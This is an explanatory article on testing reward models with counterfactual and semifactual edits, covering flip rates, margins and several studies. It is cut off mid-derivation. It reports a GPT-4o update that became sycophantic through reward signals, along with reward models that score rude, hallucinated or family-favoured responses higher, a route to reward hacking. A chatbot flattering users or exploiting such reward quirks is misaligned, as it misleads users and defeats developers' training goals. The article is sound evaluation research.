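# "Even if" tests of reward models: what an unchanged preference reveals

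## Reward models, preferences and "even if" statements

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, as an estimate of how good people would find that response. Companies use these scores to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. An "even if" test shows what a reward model reacts to. A researcher takes two responses to the same prompt, changes one of them in a known way, perhaps by making it ruder or adding a factual error, and runs the reward model on the pair again. If a response still scores higher after being made rude, the researcher can say that the reward model would have preferred it even if it had been rude, where "preferred" means only that the model gave it the higher score.

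### Training on pairs of responses

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers start with an existing language model and add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into one number. They then train the network on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a verdict from a person or another AI system on which response is better.

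The verdicts do not come with scores attached, so developers need a rule that links the two. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A network's scores can be negative, so the strength becomes p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A then gives

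P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises relative to the other.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A is friendly and suggests about ten minutes. Response B suggests boiling it until it seems done. If a reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the formula gives a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, that a judge prefers A.

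Training adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where the winner is the response the judge picked. With the egg scores, the penalty is 0.20 if the judge picked A and 1.70 if the judge picked B. The adjustment is larger in the second case, and it lowers A's score relative to B's.

The penalty does not depend on why the judge picked one response. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a judge may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the training data include only the outcome. A network can therefore lower the penalty by tracking anything that tends to accompany the winning response, such as length or polite phrasing. The signal is also weak. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF,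 a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Using the text alone, all ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### How scores shape a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage. The company gives its language model a prompt, rates the model's responses using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A reward model is a common source of such a signal, but not the only one.

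This procedure uses only the reward model's rating. If an answer scores the same with a wrong date as with the right one, the update favours neither version, so nothing at this stage steers the chatbot away from wrong dates. If the reward model adds points for flattery, the chatbot will learn to flatter more.

OpenAI published its account after a problem similar to the flattery case. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's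 standard evaluations had generally looked good before release, but none of those it used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy.

In a later case, it is easier to trace how a reward score led to a habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Staff compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without an instruction to be nerdy, although the signal had been applied only to samples with one. OpenAI does not say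 whether the signal came from a Bradley–Terry reward model, but this makes little difference to the chatbot, since the training update uses the rating regardless of what produced it.

Faults in a reward model can have several origins, including the preference labels and the pretrained language model it is built on. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) experimented with gender-biased preference labels and found that standard reward models largely reproduced the bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) documents systematic differences in values between reward models built on different language models. These differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some reward models favour the style of particular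 families of language model, so a chatbot from a favoured family can receive inflated scores regardless of the quality of its answers.

A developer cannot find faults like these by inspecting the network's weights. One way to find them is to change a response and see what happens to the score, but interpreting the score takes some care.

### Only differences between scores carry meaning

Taken alone, a score means very little. Add the same constant c to the score of every response to a prompt, and the constant cancels:

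σ((r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Adding 100 to both egg answers' scores, from 2.0 and 0.5 to 102.0 and 100.5, would leave the probability at 0.82. The training penalty uses the same difference between scores, so the comparisons cannot determine the added constant. Each comparison involves a single prompt, so the constant could differ between prompts without changing any penalty. Scores of 2.0 for advice about eggs and 3.1 for advice about tax therefore do not show that the tax advice is better. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), who brought "even if" tests to reward models, also note that a score's meaning is unclear outside a comparison.

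The margin between two scores is meaningful. Of two responses to one prompt, the chosen response is the one that the reward model scores higher, the rejected response is the other, and the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. In the egg example, the margin is 1.5. The size of the margin determines the probability in the Bradley–Terry formula, while the preference depends only on which response scores higher. Doubling both egg scores would raise the probability from 0.82 to 0.95 without changing the preference.

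### Staying equal and staying ahead

An edit is a change made to a response or a prompt to see how it affects the reward model's output. Suppose a researcher removes the friendliness from response A but keeps the recommendation of ten minutes, producing a blunt version, A′. Saying that the reward model is invariant to this edit could mean two things.

The score is invariant if r(A′) = r(A). The arbitrary constant does not affect this condition, because A and A′ answer the same prompt and the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A neural network hardly ever gives two different texts exactly the same score, so the researcher has to decide how small a change to treat as zero.

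The preference is invariant if A′ still scores higher than B, as A did. This is a weaker condition than an unchanged score, which guarantees that A′ compares with B and every other response to the prompt exactly as A did. Suppose removing the friendliness lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.4. The blunt version still beats B, which scores 0.5, so the preference is unchanged even though the reward model deducted 0.6. If B had scored 1.7, the same deduction would have reversed the preference. An unchanged preference therefore depends partly on the competitor's score, unlike an unchanged score for A.

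The difference between the two conditions matters for training because the update uses the ratings. A reward model that takes 0.6 off every blunt answer will tend to make a chatbot friendlier, even if no blunt answer ever drops below its competitor. Still, the preference is practical to test because it gives a yes or a no and allows comparisons between reward models whose scores span different ranges, where a drop of 0.6 might be large for one and trivial for another.

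A reward model's invariance to a change is a blind spot only when the change matters to people. A reward model for cooking advice arguably ought to be invariant to a change of typeface, and it is oversensitive if it reacts to one. A claim of invariance should also state the range of inputs it covers, because a model that does not react to bluntness in cooking advice may well react to it in a letter of condolence.

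### "If only" and "even if"

In everyday language, an "if only" statement describes a change that would have altered the outcome, and an "even if" statement describes one that would not have. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, use the example of a bank customer who has been refused a loan. The customer could be told "if only you had asked for a shorter term, the bank would have approved the loan" or "even if you had doubled your income, the bank would still have refused."

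Philosophers were comparing counterfactuals with "even if" statements long before AI researchers took them up. Goodman's *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947) was an early contribution, and Bennett's *Even if* (1982) later focused on "even if" statements. The earliest proposal Aryal and Keane found for explaining an AI system's decisions with "even if" cases dates from 2004.

Bennett's analysis also helps with reading a test result. His chapter *'Even if. . . '*, a reworked version of the paper, uses the example of an employer and an employee: "Even if he were to perform perfectly, she would fire him." On Bennett's account, the sentence is true as long as she would fire him if he performed perfectly. The word "even" adds nothing to the truth conditions. It signals that perfect performance lies further along some scale than the cases already under discussion, and that firing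 him there is more surprising. An "even if" statement can therefore be true but hardly worth making, as when a reward model still prefers an answer that has lost a comma. The same statement is well worth making if the answer has lost its only correct fact.

In AI research the two kinds of statement have given their names to two kinds of edited input. Jiang and colleagues define them for reward models as follows. Let A be the chosen response, B the rejected one, and A′ an edited version of A. Then

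- A′ is a counterfactual if r(A′) < r(B), so that the preference flips;
- A′ is a semifactual if r(A′) ≥ r(B), so that the preference stays as it was.

Similarly, an edited version of the rejected response, B′, is a counterfactual if it scores higher than A and a semifactual otherwise. A tie counts as a semifactual. Philosophers often use "counterfactual" more broadly, for any supposition contrary to fact, which makes semifactuals a special case. The narrower sense, in which the outcome has to change, is more useful for sorting edits.

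The blunt egg answer is a semifactual because, at 1.4 against 0.5, the reward model would have preferred A even if it had been blunt. Suppose the researcher then restores the friendly tone and changes ten minutes to two, which would leave the yolk liquid. If this version scores 0.1, it is a counterfactual, because the reward model would have preferred B if A had given the wrong time. A reward model should behave roughly like this, with a small deduction for tone and one for the error that is large enough to reverse the preference.

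But suppose a second reward model gives the two-minute answer 1.9. The preference survives, so the wrong answer is a semifactual too, and a much more worrying one than the blunt answer. The error barely changed the score, so training a chatbot on such scores would do little to discourage similar errors. This semifactual seems to show something the second model ignores, which is what a developer looking for blind spots wants to know, whereas the counterfactual showed something that affects the first model's scores. Yet the blunt answer was also a semifactual, and there the edit did change the score, though not by enough to change the order. Does an unchanged preference reveal more about what a reward model ignores than a flipped one does?

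## How the test is run on a reward model, and what the first study found

A preference can stay the same only because the edit was weak, so what an unchanged preference reveals depends partly on how the edit was made. Jiang and colleagues at Imperial College London and J.P. Morgan AI Research presented their procedure at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025. A second language model rewrites the responses in a comparison, changing one attribute at a time. The reward model scores the rewritten versions, and the researcher sorts the new comparisons, which closely resemble the original, by whether the preference flipped. The group draws on psychology to support treating such contrasts as evidence of what causally influenced the preference.

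### The four sets

Either response can be the one that changes, and the preference either flips or stays, so there are four sets of edited responses. With A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one, they are:

| Edited response | Counterfactual | Semifactual |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, A′ | r(A′) < r(B) | r(A′) ≥ r(B) |
| Rejected, B′ | r(B′) > r(A) | r(B′) ≤ r(A) |

The researcher changes only one response at a time, and the other keeps its original score. In the earlier egg example, A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. If the researcher adds a cooking time to B and its score rises to 1.8, the new version is a semifactual because it still scores lower than A. If the researcher also makes B friendlier and its score reaches 2.1, that version is a counterfactual because it now scores higher than A.

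The inequalities are easier to interpret in terms of the margin, m = r(A) − r(B). An edit flips the preference if it lowers the chosen response's score, or raises the rejected response's score, by more than m. In the egg example, m is 1.5.

These definitions don't require d or g to be positive. An edit meant to damage A may raise its score instead, and the edited answer then counts as a semifactual, along with answers whose edits had no effect.

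### Writing the edits

Jiang and colleagues specified by hand 15 high-level attributes on which people might judge an answer, such as correctness, clarity, informativeness and whether the response avoids answering. With 15 attributes and two responses, a single comparison yields up to 30 edited responses.

The rewriting model is prompted twice, first to find the words in the response that bear on the attribute, and then to rewrite the response around those words. For correctness in the egg answer, the relevant words would be "about ten minutes", and a rewrite might change ten to two while leaving the friendly opening alone. Locating the words first should help keep the edit narrow, but it doesn't guarantee that nothing else changes.

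The second prompt also specifies the direction of the edit. The rewriting model must make the chosen response worse than the rejected one, or the rejected response better than the chosen one, depending on which it is editing. In either case, it tries to produce an edit that should reverse the preference as far as the attribute is concerned.

The semifactuals in this study are therefore edits that failed to flip the preference. Someone who wanted an informative "even if" statement, like the one about the doubled income, would look for the largest edit that leaves the outcome unchanged. Jiang and colleagues did not do this, so an edit in their semifactual sets may be large or very small.

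The instruction makes some of these failures useful. If the rewriting model followed it, the edited chosen response is worse than its competitor on the attribute, yet the reward model still scores it higher. That would be alarming for correctness but may be sensible for friendliness. The sorting step cannot separate these cases because it uses only the reward model's scores.

Writing the edits does not involve the reward model, so a researcher can write them once and score the same texts with several reward models. Any difference in the results then comes from the reward models and their margins. However, the edits do not target any particular model's weaknesses.

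### How often the procedure finds a flip

The first experiment tested whether the procedure could produce the edited responses it was designed for. Jiang and colleagues used three datasets, including HelpSteer2, Nvidia's public collection of rated responses. They ran three small reward models on 30 comparisons, with five random seeds, and compared the results with two baselines that altered text without targeting attributes, though they report only one baseline for HelpSteer2.

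The difficult part of the test was finding counterfactuals for both responses, meaning at least one edit that made the chosen response lose and at least one that made the rejected response win. The attribute-based procedure did this in 69%, 80% and 33% of cases on the three datasets, while no baseline exceeded 26%. With 30 comparisons, each one changes the result by about 3 percentage points, so the advantage is hard to attribute to chance on the first two datasets but less certain on the third.

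Nearly every method produced semifactuals easily. This was almost inevitable, because an unedited copy of the chosen response already satisfies the definition's requirement that r(A′) ≥ r(B), and so does a copy with one comma removed. High semifactual coverage is therefore almost no evidence of a method's quality, whereas high counterfactual coverage at least shows that the method's edits are strong enough to change the reward model's preference.

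The figure of 0.33 means that in two thirds of those cases, at least one of the two responses had no edit that reversed the preference, even though the rewriting model had a list of attributes to work with. The margins may have been wide, the rewrites may have been weak, or the listed attributes may have had little effect on the reward model's scores, and coverage alone doesn't show which.

### Flip rates for single attributes

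A developer usually wants to know about a reward model's general behaviour, which a single comparison cannot reveal. For this, Jiang and colleagues repeated the edits over up to 500 comparisons per dataset and calculated a flip rate for each attribute:

flip rate = (comparisons in which the edit flips the preference) / (comparisons edited)

If correctness edits to the chosen response reverse 200 of 500 preferences, the flip rate is 0.40. The other 300 edited responses are semifactuals, so the semifactual share is 0.60. This share is always one minus the flip rate, so reporting it as well adds no information. Any further information from unchanged preferences has to come from the edited texts and their scores.

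With 500 comparisons, the sampling error of a flip rate is at most about four percentage points either way, at the usual 95% level. A more serious problem is that the rate depends on the margins in the dataset. Suppose a reward model deducts 0.6 from every chosen answer that becomes blunt. The edit then flips the preference wherever the margin is below 0.6. The flip rate for bluntness is 0.20 on a dataset where a fifth of the comparisons are that close and 0.50 on one where half are, although the deduction is the same. A flip rate of 0.20 for one model and 0.50 for another therefore does not establish that the second is more sensitive to the attribute.

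Comparing attributes within one model and one dataset avoids much of this problem, because the margins are the same for every attribute. If correctness edits flip 40% of preferences and clarity edits flip 10%, the correctness edits had larger effects in the intended direction, at least in the close comparisons. This may be because the reward model gives correctness more weight, or because it was easier for the rewriting model to add an error than to make a sentence unclear.

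### Editing the chosen and the rejected response gives different answers

A reward model that is sensitive to an attribute should react both when the chosen response loses it and when the rejected response gains it. The study makes it possible to check this because each attribute has one flip rate for edits to the chosen response and another for edits to the rejected response. Jiang and colleagues compared the two resulting rankings of attributes using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings. Tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

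The tau values ran from 0.03 to 0.49. Fifteen attributes form 105 pairs, so, ignoring ties, a tau of 0.03 means the two rankings agree on 54 pairs and disagree on 51. A tau of 0.49 means they agree on 78 and disagree on 27. At the low end, knowing which attributes matter when the chosen response gets worse barely helps predict which ones matter when the rejected response gets better.

The margin cannot explain this, because d and g have to exceed the same m, so the edits themselves must have had different effects. This is probably partly because the answers had more room to get worse than to improve. The rewriting model can always make a correct answer wrong, but it cannot make B more correct than A if A is already right. Similarly, it can make a clear answer much less clear, but only slightly clearer.

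*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later study, includes scored examples that show the asymmetry within single comparisons. The study trained a language model to describe what a reward model rewards, then tested each description by adding the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. In one example, the prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. A reward model called RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.812 to a worked solution ending in v = 24 and 2.391 to a bare answer of v = 4, a margin of 2.421. (Both are wrong; v is −1.) Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first answer lowered its score by 3.586, enough to flip the preference. Adding such an explanation to the second raised its score by only 1.312, which left the preference unchanged.

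Another example used a different reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, and a question about what colour red and blue make when mixed. The model scored a neatly formatted answer 1.137 higher than a chatty one. The researchers tested three qualities related to concise wording or tidy presentation. Removing any one of them from the formatted answer lowered its score by more than 1.137, which flipped the preference. Adding any one of them to the chatty answer did not flip it, although one addition came within 0.04 of doing so. A researcher would therefore call the model sensitive to presentation after editing only the chosen response, but insensitive after editing only the rejected one.

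Researchers should therefore state which response they edited when they report a flip rate. Averaging the rates for the two responses would hide the disagreement between them, and a low rate for one response is weak evidence of invariance if the other has not been tested.

### A rude edit that raised the score

Besides flip rates, which summarise hundreds of comparisons, Jiang and colleagues present individual comparisons, showing which edits flipped the preference and which did not. They also show how to extract representative examples automatically, so a developer does not have to read every rewrite. The comparisons they discuss include one about a dog fight and one about a phone number.

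The most revealing edit in the study inserted the words "the hell" into a refusal. It did not change which of the two responses being compared was preferred, but some of the reward models scored the ruder refusal higher than the original.

The flip rate counts this edit as a zero, just like an edit that the reward model ignored, even though the models that raised the score reacted to the insertion in the wrong direction. Raising the score of a response that is already ahead can't cause a flip, however large the increase, because the response stays ahead. An attribute with many such zeros has a low flip rate, so a developer who looked only at flip rates would classify the error as insensitivity.

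Jiang and colleagues followed up on the finding by running 110 comparisons on each of five reward models. The models preferred the rude version in 75%, 51%, 56%, 30% and 15% of comparisons. A model with no preference would usually score between about 41% and 59% by chance. The first model clearly preferred the rude version, and the second and third had no preference that 110 comparisons could detect. The last two preferred the version without the phrase, though even the fifth chose the rude one about one time in seven.

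The follow-up is a better test of rudeness than the original comparison. In the original, the edited refusal was compared with a different response, so the insertion had to overcome whatever margin already separated them. When the rude version is compared with its polite twin, the starting margin is zero, and even a small reward for rudeness decides the winner. The results also show that one reward model's behaviour reveals little about another's, since the same kind of insertion raised the first model's score and lowered the fifth's.

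Training uses the scores themselves, so a reward model that adds points for "the hell" will encourage the phrase whenever the chatbot produces it. A developer who looked only at flip rates would have no warning of this.

Score changes behind an unchanged preference are easy to find in newer reward models too. He and colleagues print three examples from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, a small reward model released in 2025, each with an edit to both responses:

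| Question in the prompt | Margin before editing | Rejected response, behaviour added | Chosen response, behaviour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are used for entertainment? | 4.086 | −1.820 to −0.621 | 2.266 to 0.863 |
| Why can cattle fly? | 6.765 | 0.297 to 3.031 | 7.062 to 5.750 |
| Why are waves always on land? | 8.781 | −4.156 to −1.688 | 4.625 to 4.312 |

All six edits moved the score in the direction the researchers predicted, and none flipped the preference. In the cattle example, the edit added a direct answer at the start, "No—cattle cannot fly", which raised the rejected response's score by 2.734. That is a large increase, but the response had trailed by 6.765. The examples show that all six edits can produce semifactuals even when the model clearly reacts to them. They don't show how common this pattern is, because He and colleagues picked them to illustrate the edits.

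A simple remedy is to record the scores. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for reducing a reward model's reliance on superficial cues, uses edits to the chosen response that keep its content and neutralise features such as formatting or tone. For every edit, it includes both the change in margin and a yes-or-no indicator of a flip, then combines their averages:

sensitivity = average margin change + μ × share of edits that flip the preference

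The weight μ sets how much a flip adds to the total. This measure can register an edit even if the preference doesn't reverse. To catch the rude refusal, the researcher would also need to record the sign of each change, because a score that rises after a harmful edit needs a different fix from one that falls after a harmless edit.

### The reward models in the study

Most of the evidence comes from small models, some of which were old when the study appeared. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* dates from January 2023 and its *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* from the following month. Both build on DeBERTa-v3-large, a text-reading network with fewer than half a billion parameters. Only the second version's list of training datasets includes HH-RLHF, one of the sources of comparisons in the study, and this difference affects how the two models can be compared.

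The strongest model Jiang and colleagues tested was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. When they wrote, it ranked seventh on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. By September 2025 it had fallen to eleventh, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The gap with newer models is larger on a wider set of tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces the next generation of the same family, gives the older model an average of about 70 over seven benchmarks and the best new eight-billion-parameter model about 89.

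These flip rates therefore describe reward models that developers have since surpassed. But the weaknesses of the flip rate follow from its definition, so they would affect a measurement on any reward model that gives scores.

Jiang and colleagues claim only that the edited comparisons describe a reward model's local behaviour, around one comparison at a time. They also acknowledge that the attributes are specified by hand, and later researchers have concentrated on this limitation.

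### Later tests of the method

He and colleagues ran an adapted version of the method as a baseline on three reward models, including the small Skywork model from 2025. For each of 300 response pairs, the language model GPT-4o picked three attributes from the fixed list. Another model then strengthened each attribute in the lower-scored response, which should raise that response's score, and weakened it in the higher-scored response, which should lower that response's score. Both predictions held for 21% of the attributes on FsfairX, 23% on the Skywork model and 19% on RM-Mistral-7B.

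These success rates count any movement of the score in the expected direction, however small, rather than flips in preference, so the low figures are surprising. An edit with no systematic effect would still raise the score about half the time, yet the success rate for strengthening alone was between 25% and 30%. The editing procedure of He and colleagues probably explains this, because a language model first discards attributes that do not separate the two responses in the right direction. If the discarded attributes count as failures, much of the shortfall reflects a poor match between the attribute list and the pair of responses, and is weak evidence about the reward model's sensitivity.

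The fixed list seems to be a handicap. A word such as "verbosity" does not specify whether the reward model likes more of it or less, whereas "answers the question before giving context" describes something an editor can add or remove. When GPT-4o described the relevant differences in its own words, both predictions held for 35% to 38% of its descriptions. The explainer that He and colleagues trained reached 38% to 48%, although it had been rewarded in training for passing this kind of test. He and colleagues also object to the amount of work, since each new comparison requires rewriting and scoring for every attribute. At full scale, rewriting both responses in 500 comparisons for each of 15 attributes takes 15,000 rewrites.

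Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used the attribute prompts for a harder task, finding outright scoring errors. They trained reward models based on Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, using two datasets concerned with harmful requests. An edited response counted only if it stayed in its original class, so that a harmless answer had to remain harmless, and the reward model ranked it incorrectly against the competing response. The attribute prompts found bad responses that the reward model scored too high, but did not find good responses that it scored too low.

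Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the failure to writing the edits without using the reward model being tested. Their method uses the reward model's scores to steer the writing, word by word, towards a good answer with a low score or a bad answer with a high one. They tried each prompt only once per example because of the cost, so repeated attempts might have done better. Their criterion also requires more than a flipped preference. If an edit makes a harmless answer harmful and the reward model then prefers the other answer, Jiang and colleagues would count the edit as a counterfactual, while Pathmanathan and Huang would consider the reward model's new preference correct.

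A fixed list can also miss faults that nobody thought to include. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose biases and refine them over repeated rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model with open weights, often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. An edit for correctness might have exposed the preference for hallucinated content, but it is hard to see which high-level quality would have led anyone to test for redundant spacing.

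Even when the researcher has chosen the right attribute, the rewriting model may change more than it was asked to. A rewrite meant to remove politeness might also shorten the answer, and the researcher would then attribute to politeness an effect caused by length. Unintended changes can also hide a real effect, which matters directly for semifactuals. If the rewriting model adds a factual error but also smooths the prose, the gain from the smoother prose can cancel the loss from the error, so the preference stays the same and the reward model appears insensitive to factual errors.

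Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, address this problem by rewriting twice. They have a language model change the attribute, then change it back, and they compare the scores of the two rewritten versions. The model produced both versions, so incidental changes such as tidier grammar tend to appear in both and largely cancel out. The result estimates the attribute's average effect on the score and does not depend on a preference flipping. Jiang and colleagues compare a rewritten response with an untouched one, so their flips and their semifactuals also reflect any other changes the rewriting model made.

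## What an unchanged preference does and does not show

An unchanged preference would be hard to interpret even if the rewriting model changed only one attribute in each edit, because the score behind the preference may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### Three kinds of semifactual

Suppose another reward model gives the two egg answers the same scores as before: 2.0 for A, the friendly answer that recommends about ten minutes, and 0.5 for B, which recommends boiling the egg until it seems done. A researcher makes four separate edits to A and has the model score each result.

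| Edit to A | New score | New margin over B | Probability that a judge prefers it to B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "about ten minutes" becomes "around ten minutes" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | unchanged |
| ten minutes becomes five | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | unchanged |
| an insult is added | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.89 | unchanged |
| ten minutes becomes two | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.45 | flipped |

The probabilities come from putting the new margin into the Bradley–Terry formula.

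The first three edited answers are all semifactuals, but only the swap of "about" for "around" is consistent with invariance. The five-minute answer lost a full point, so the model reacted to the wrong time. The insult raised the score by 0.6, much as "the hell" did with some real reward models. A researcher who records only which answer the model prefers gets the same result for all three.

Jiang and colleagues' semifactual category does not distinguish a score between the two original scores, like the five-minute answer's, from one that moves away from the competitor's score, like the insulting answer's. They list this among the limitations of their method.

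A reward model's scores can also change overall while most of its preferences stay the same. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the winner and the loser in some of the comparisons. Swapping about 16% of them halved the average margin of a small DeBERTa model, and swapping about 33% halved that of a larger model based on Gemma. With 10% swapped, however, the share of comparisons ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The benefit of picking shrank as more comparisons were swapped, and vanished at 50%. A change of scale alone would not have this effect, because halving every score leaves every preference unchanged.

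### The competitor's part in the result

Now suppose that B had been a better answer and had scored 1.5 instead of 0.5. The five-minute answer still scores 1.0, one point less than A, so the reward model penalizes the error by the same amount as before. But the five-minute answer now scores below B, and its probability of being preferred to B is σ(−0.5), or 0.38. This makes the same edit a counterfactual instead of a semifactual.

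An edit flips the preference only if it lowers the chosen response's score by more than the margin, so an unchanged preference shows only that any loss was no larger than the margin. With a margin of 1.5, the score may have fallen by up to 1.5, stayed the same or risen by any amount. With a margin of 0.05, an unchanged preference rules out a loss of more than 0.05, but the score may still have risen.

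The change in margin does not have this problem. *DynaCF* keeps the rejected response fixed while it edits the chosen one, so the rejected response's score cancels:

(r(A) − r(B)) − (r(A′) − r(B)) = r(A) − r(A′) = d

The result would be the same with any competitor.

Since the margin matters so much, the way researchers select comparisons affects how many semifactuals they find. Jiang and colleagues kept only HelpSteer2 pairs in which people had rated one response higher on all five aspects. They calculated flip rates only for comparisons on which their three reward models agreed. Both filters probably favour wide margins, and therefore unchanged preferences. The first filter may help explain why they found flips for both responses in only a third of HelpSteer2 cases. But HelpSteer2 responses are also much longer, so rewriting a few words changes less of the text.

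The strength of the edit also affects how often a preference stays unchanged. Normally, the rewriting model had to centre its changes on the words it had linked to the attribute. In a side experiment without that instruction, it made larger changes, and the share of comparisons in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF with at least one semifactual for each response fell from 74% to 13%. The reward models were the same, so the drop reflects the change in editing instructions rather than any difference in what the models ignore.

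### Causes that work together

With the original margin of 1.5, A scores 2.0 and the rejected answer, B, scores 0.5. The researcher could try to repair B by adding a cooking time, which raises its score to 1.5. Adding only a tip about cooling the egg in cold water also raises it to 1.5. Neither version beats A. With both repairs, B scores 2.5 and wins.

Jiang and colleagues call an attribute strongly relevant to a comparison if editing it flips the preference, and weakly relevant if it does not. Both repairs are therefore weakly relevant, although together they decide the outcome. Their effects simply add up, and each is too small to overcome the margin alone. The same can happen with the chosen response if it has two strengths worth 1.0 each and the researcher removes only one at a time.

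The researcher could have suspected this from the scores, since two gains of 1.0 add up to more than 1.5. But in a real reward model, a second repair may add less once the first is in place, so the researcher still has to score the answer with both. Testing every pair of 15 attributes takes 105 edits per response, and testing every possible combination takes 32,767.

Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, give a real example from credit scoring. A model rates a 22-year-old's loan application as a moderate risk. They first looked at how far each feature could change by itself without altering the rating, then how far all nine could change together.

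| Feature | Customer's value | Range when changed alone | Range when all features may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19 to 75 | 19 to 22 |
| Housing | rented | rented, owned or free | rented |
| Loan amount (euros) | 4,000 | 2,127 to 8,424 | 4,000 to 5,389 |
| Duration (months) | 30 | 6 to 44 | 26 to 33 |

Changing only the age, to any value in the data from 19 to 75, leaves the rating unchanged. Someone who tested only single changes would conclude that the model ignores age in this case, but the joint range suggests that higher ages alter the rating in some combinations with the other permitted changes. However, the joint ranges trade off against each other, so a set that allowed more ages might have had to allow fewer loan amounts.

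An outcome can also stay the same after a large change because another feature compensates. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, describe a borrower with a middling credit score who gets a loan of $20,000 and would still have got one of $65,000, but not one of $70,000. As the hypothetical loan grows, its amount counts less and less in favour of approval, while the unchanged credit score contributes more. Aryal and Keane looked for this pattern in about 10,000 of the best semifactuals from eight methods and seven tabular datasets, and found it in 89%.

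In those cases the model was reacting to the feature that changed, so the semifactual was not evidence of invariance. The figure may not apply to reward models, because methods for tabular data usually look for the largest change that preserves the outcome, while many edits to responses are small. Still, it counts against reading "even if" as "regardless of". In their earlier survey, Aryal and Keane proposed that a fair semifactual should not depend on subtle interactions with other variables. In later work, they accept that other features are often involved and propose naming the most important one. For the five-minute egg answer, a fuller statement might be that A would have won even with the wrong time, because the reward model scores its friendly tone so highly.

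### One flip and one non-flip

Suppose a developer claims that tone does not affect a reward model's scores for cooking advice. If the claim is true, a change of tone leaves both scores in a comparison unchanged, so the preference cannot flip. A single flip caused by a change of tone therefore refutes the claim, even if many earlier edits left the preference unchanged.

The refutation depends on the edit having changed only the tone, and on how strictly the developer means "invariant". If the word allows the score to change by up to 0.1, a flip on a comparison with a margin of 0.02 doesn't refute the claim, because a permitted drop could have caused it. For a flip to refute the claim, the margin has to be at least 0.1.

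A single non-flip gives the claim very little support, because a model that reacts to tone will often produce one too. Suppose the only alternative to invariance is a model in which changes of tone flip 20% of preferences. An invariant model leaves the preference unchanged with probability 1, and the sensitive one does so with probability 0.8. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after one non-flip, put the probability of invariance at

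1 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.56

One flip would have taken it to zero.

### Sixty edits without a flip

Many non-flips together are more informative, and medical statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much, called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains it for surgeons who report operations without complications. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. If a researcher makes 60 edits and sees no flips, the upper limit for the probability of a flip is about 3/60, or 5%.

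Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit. If each edit has probability p of causing a flip, and the edits are independent, the probability of no flips in n edits is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

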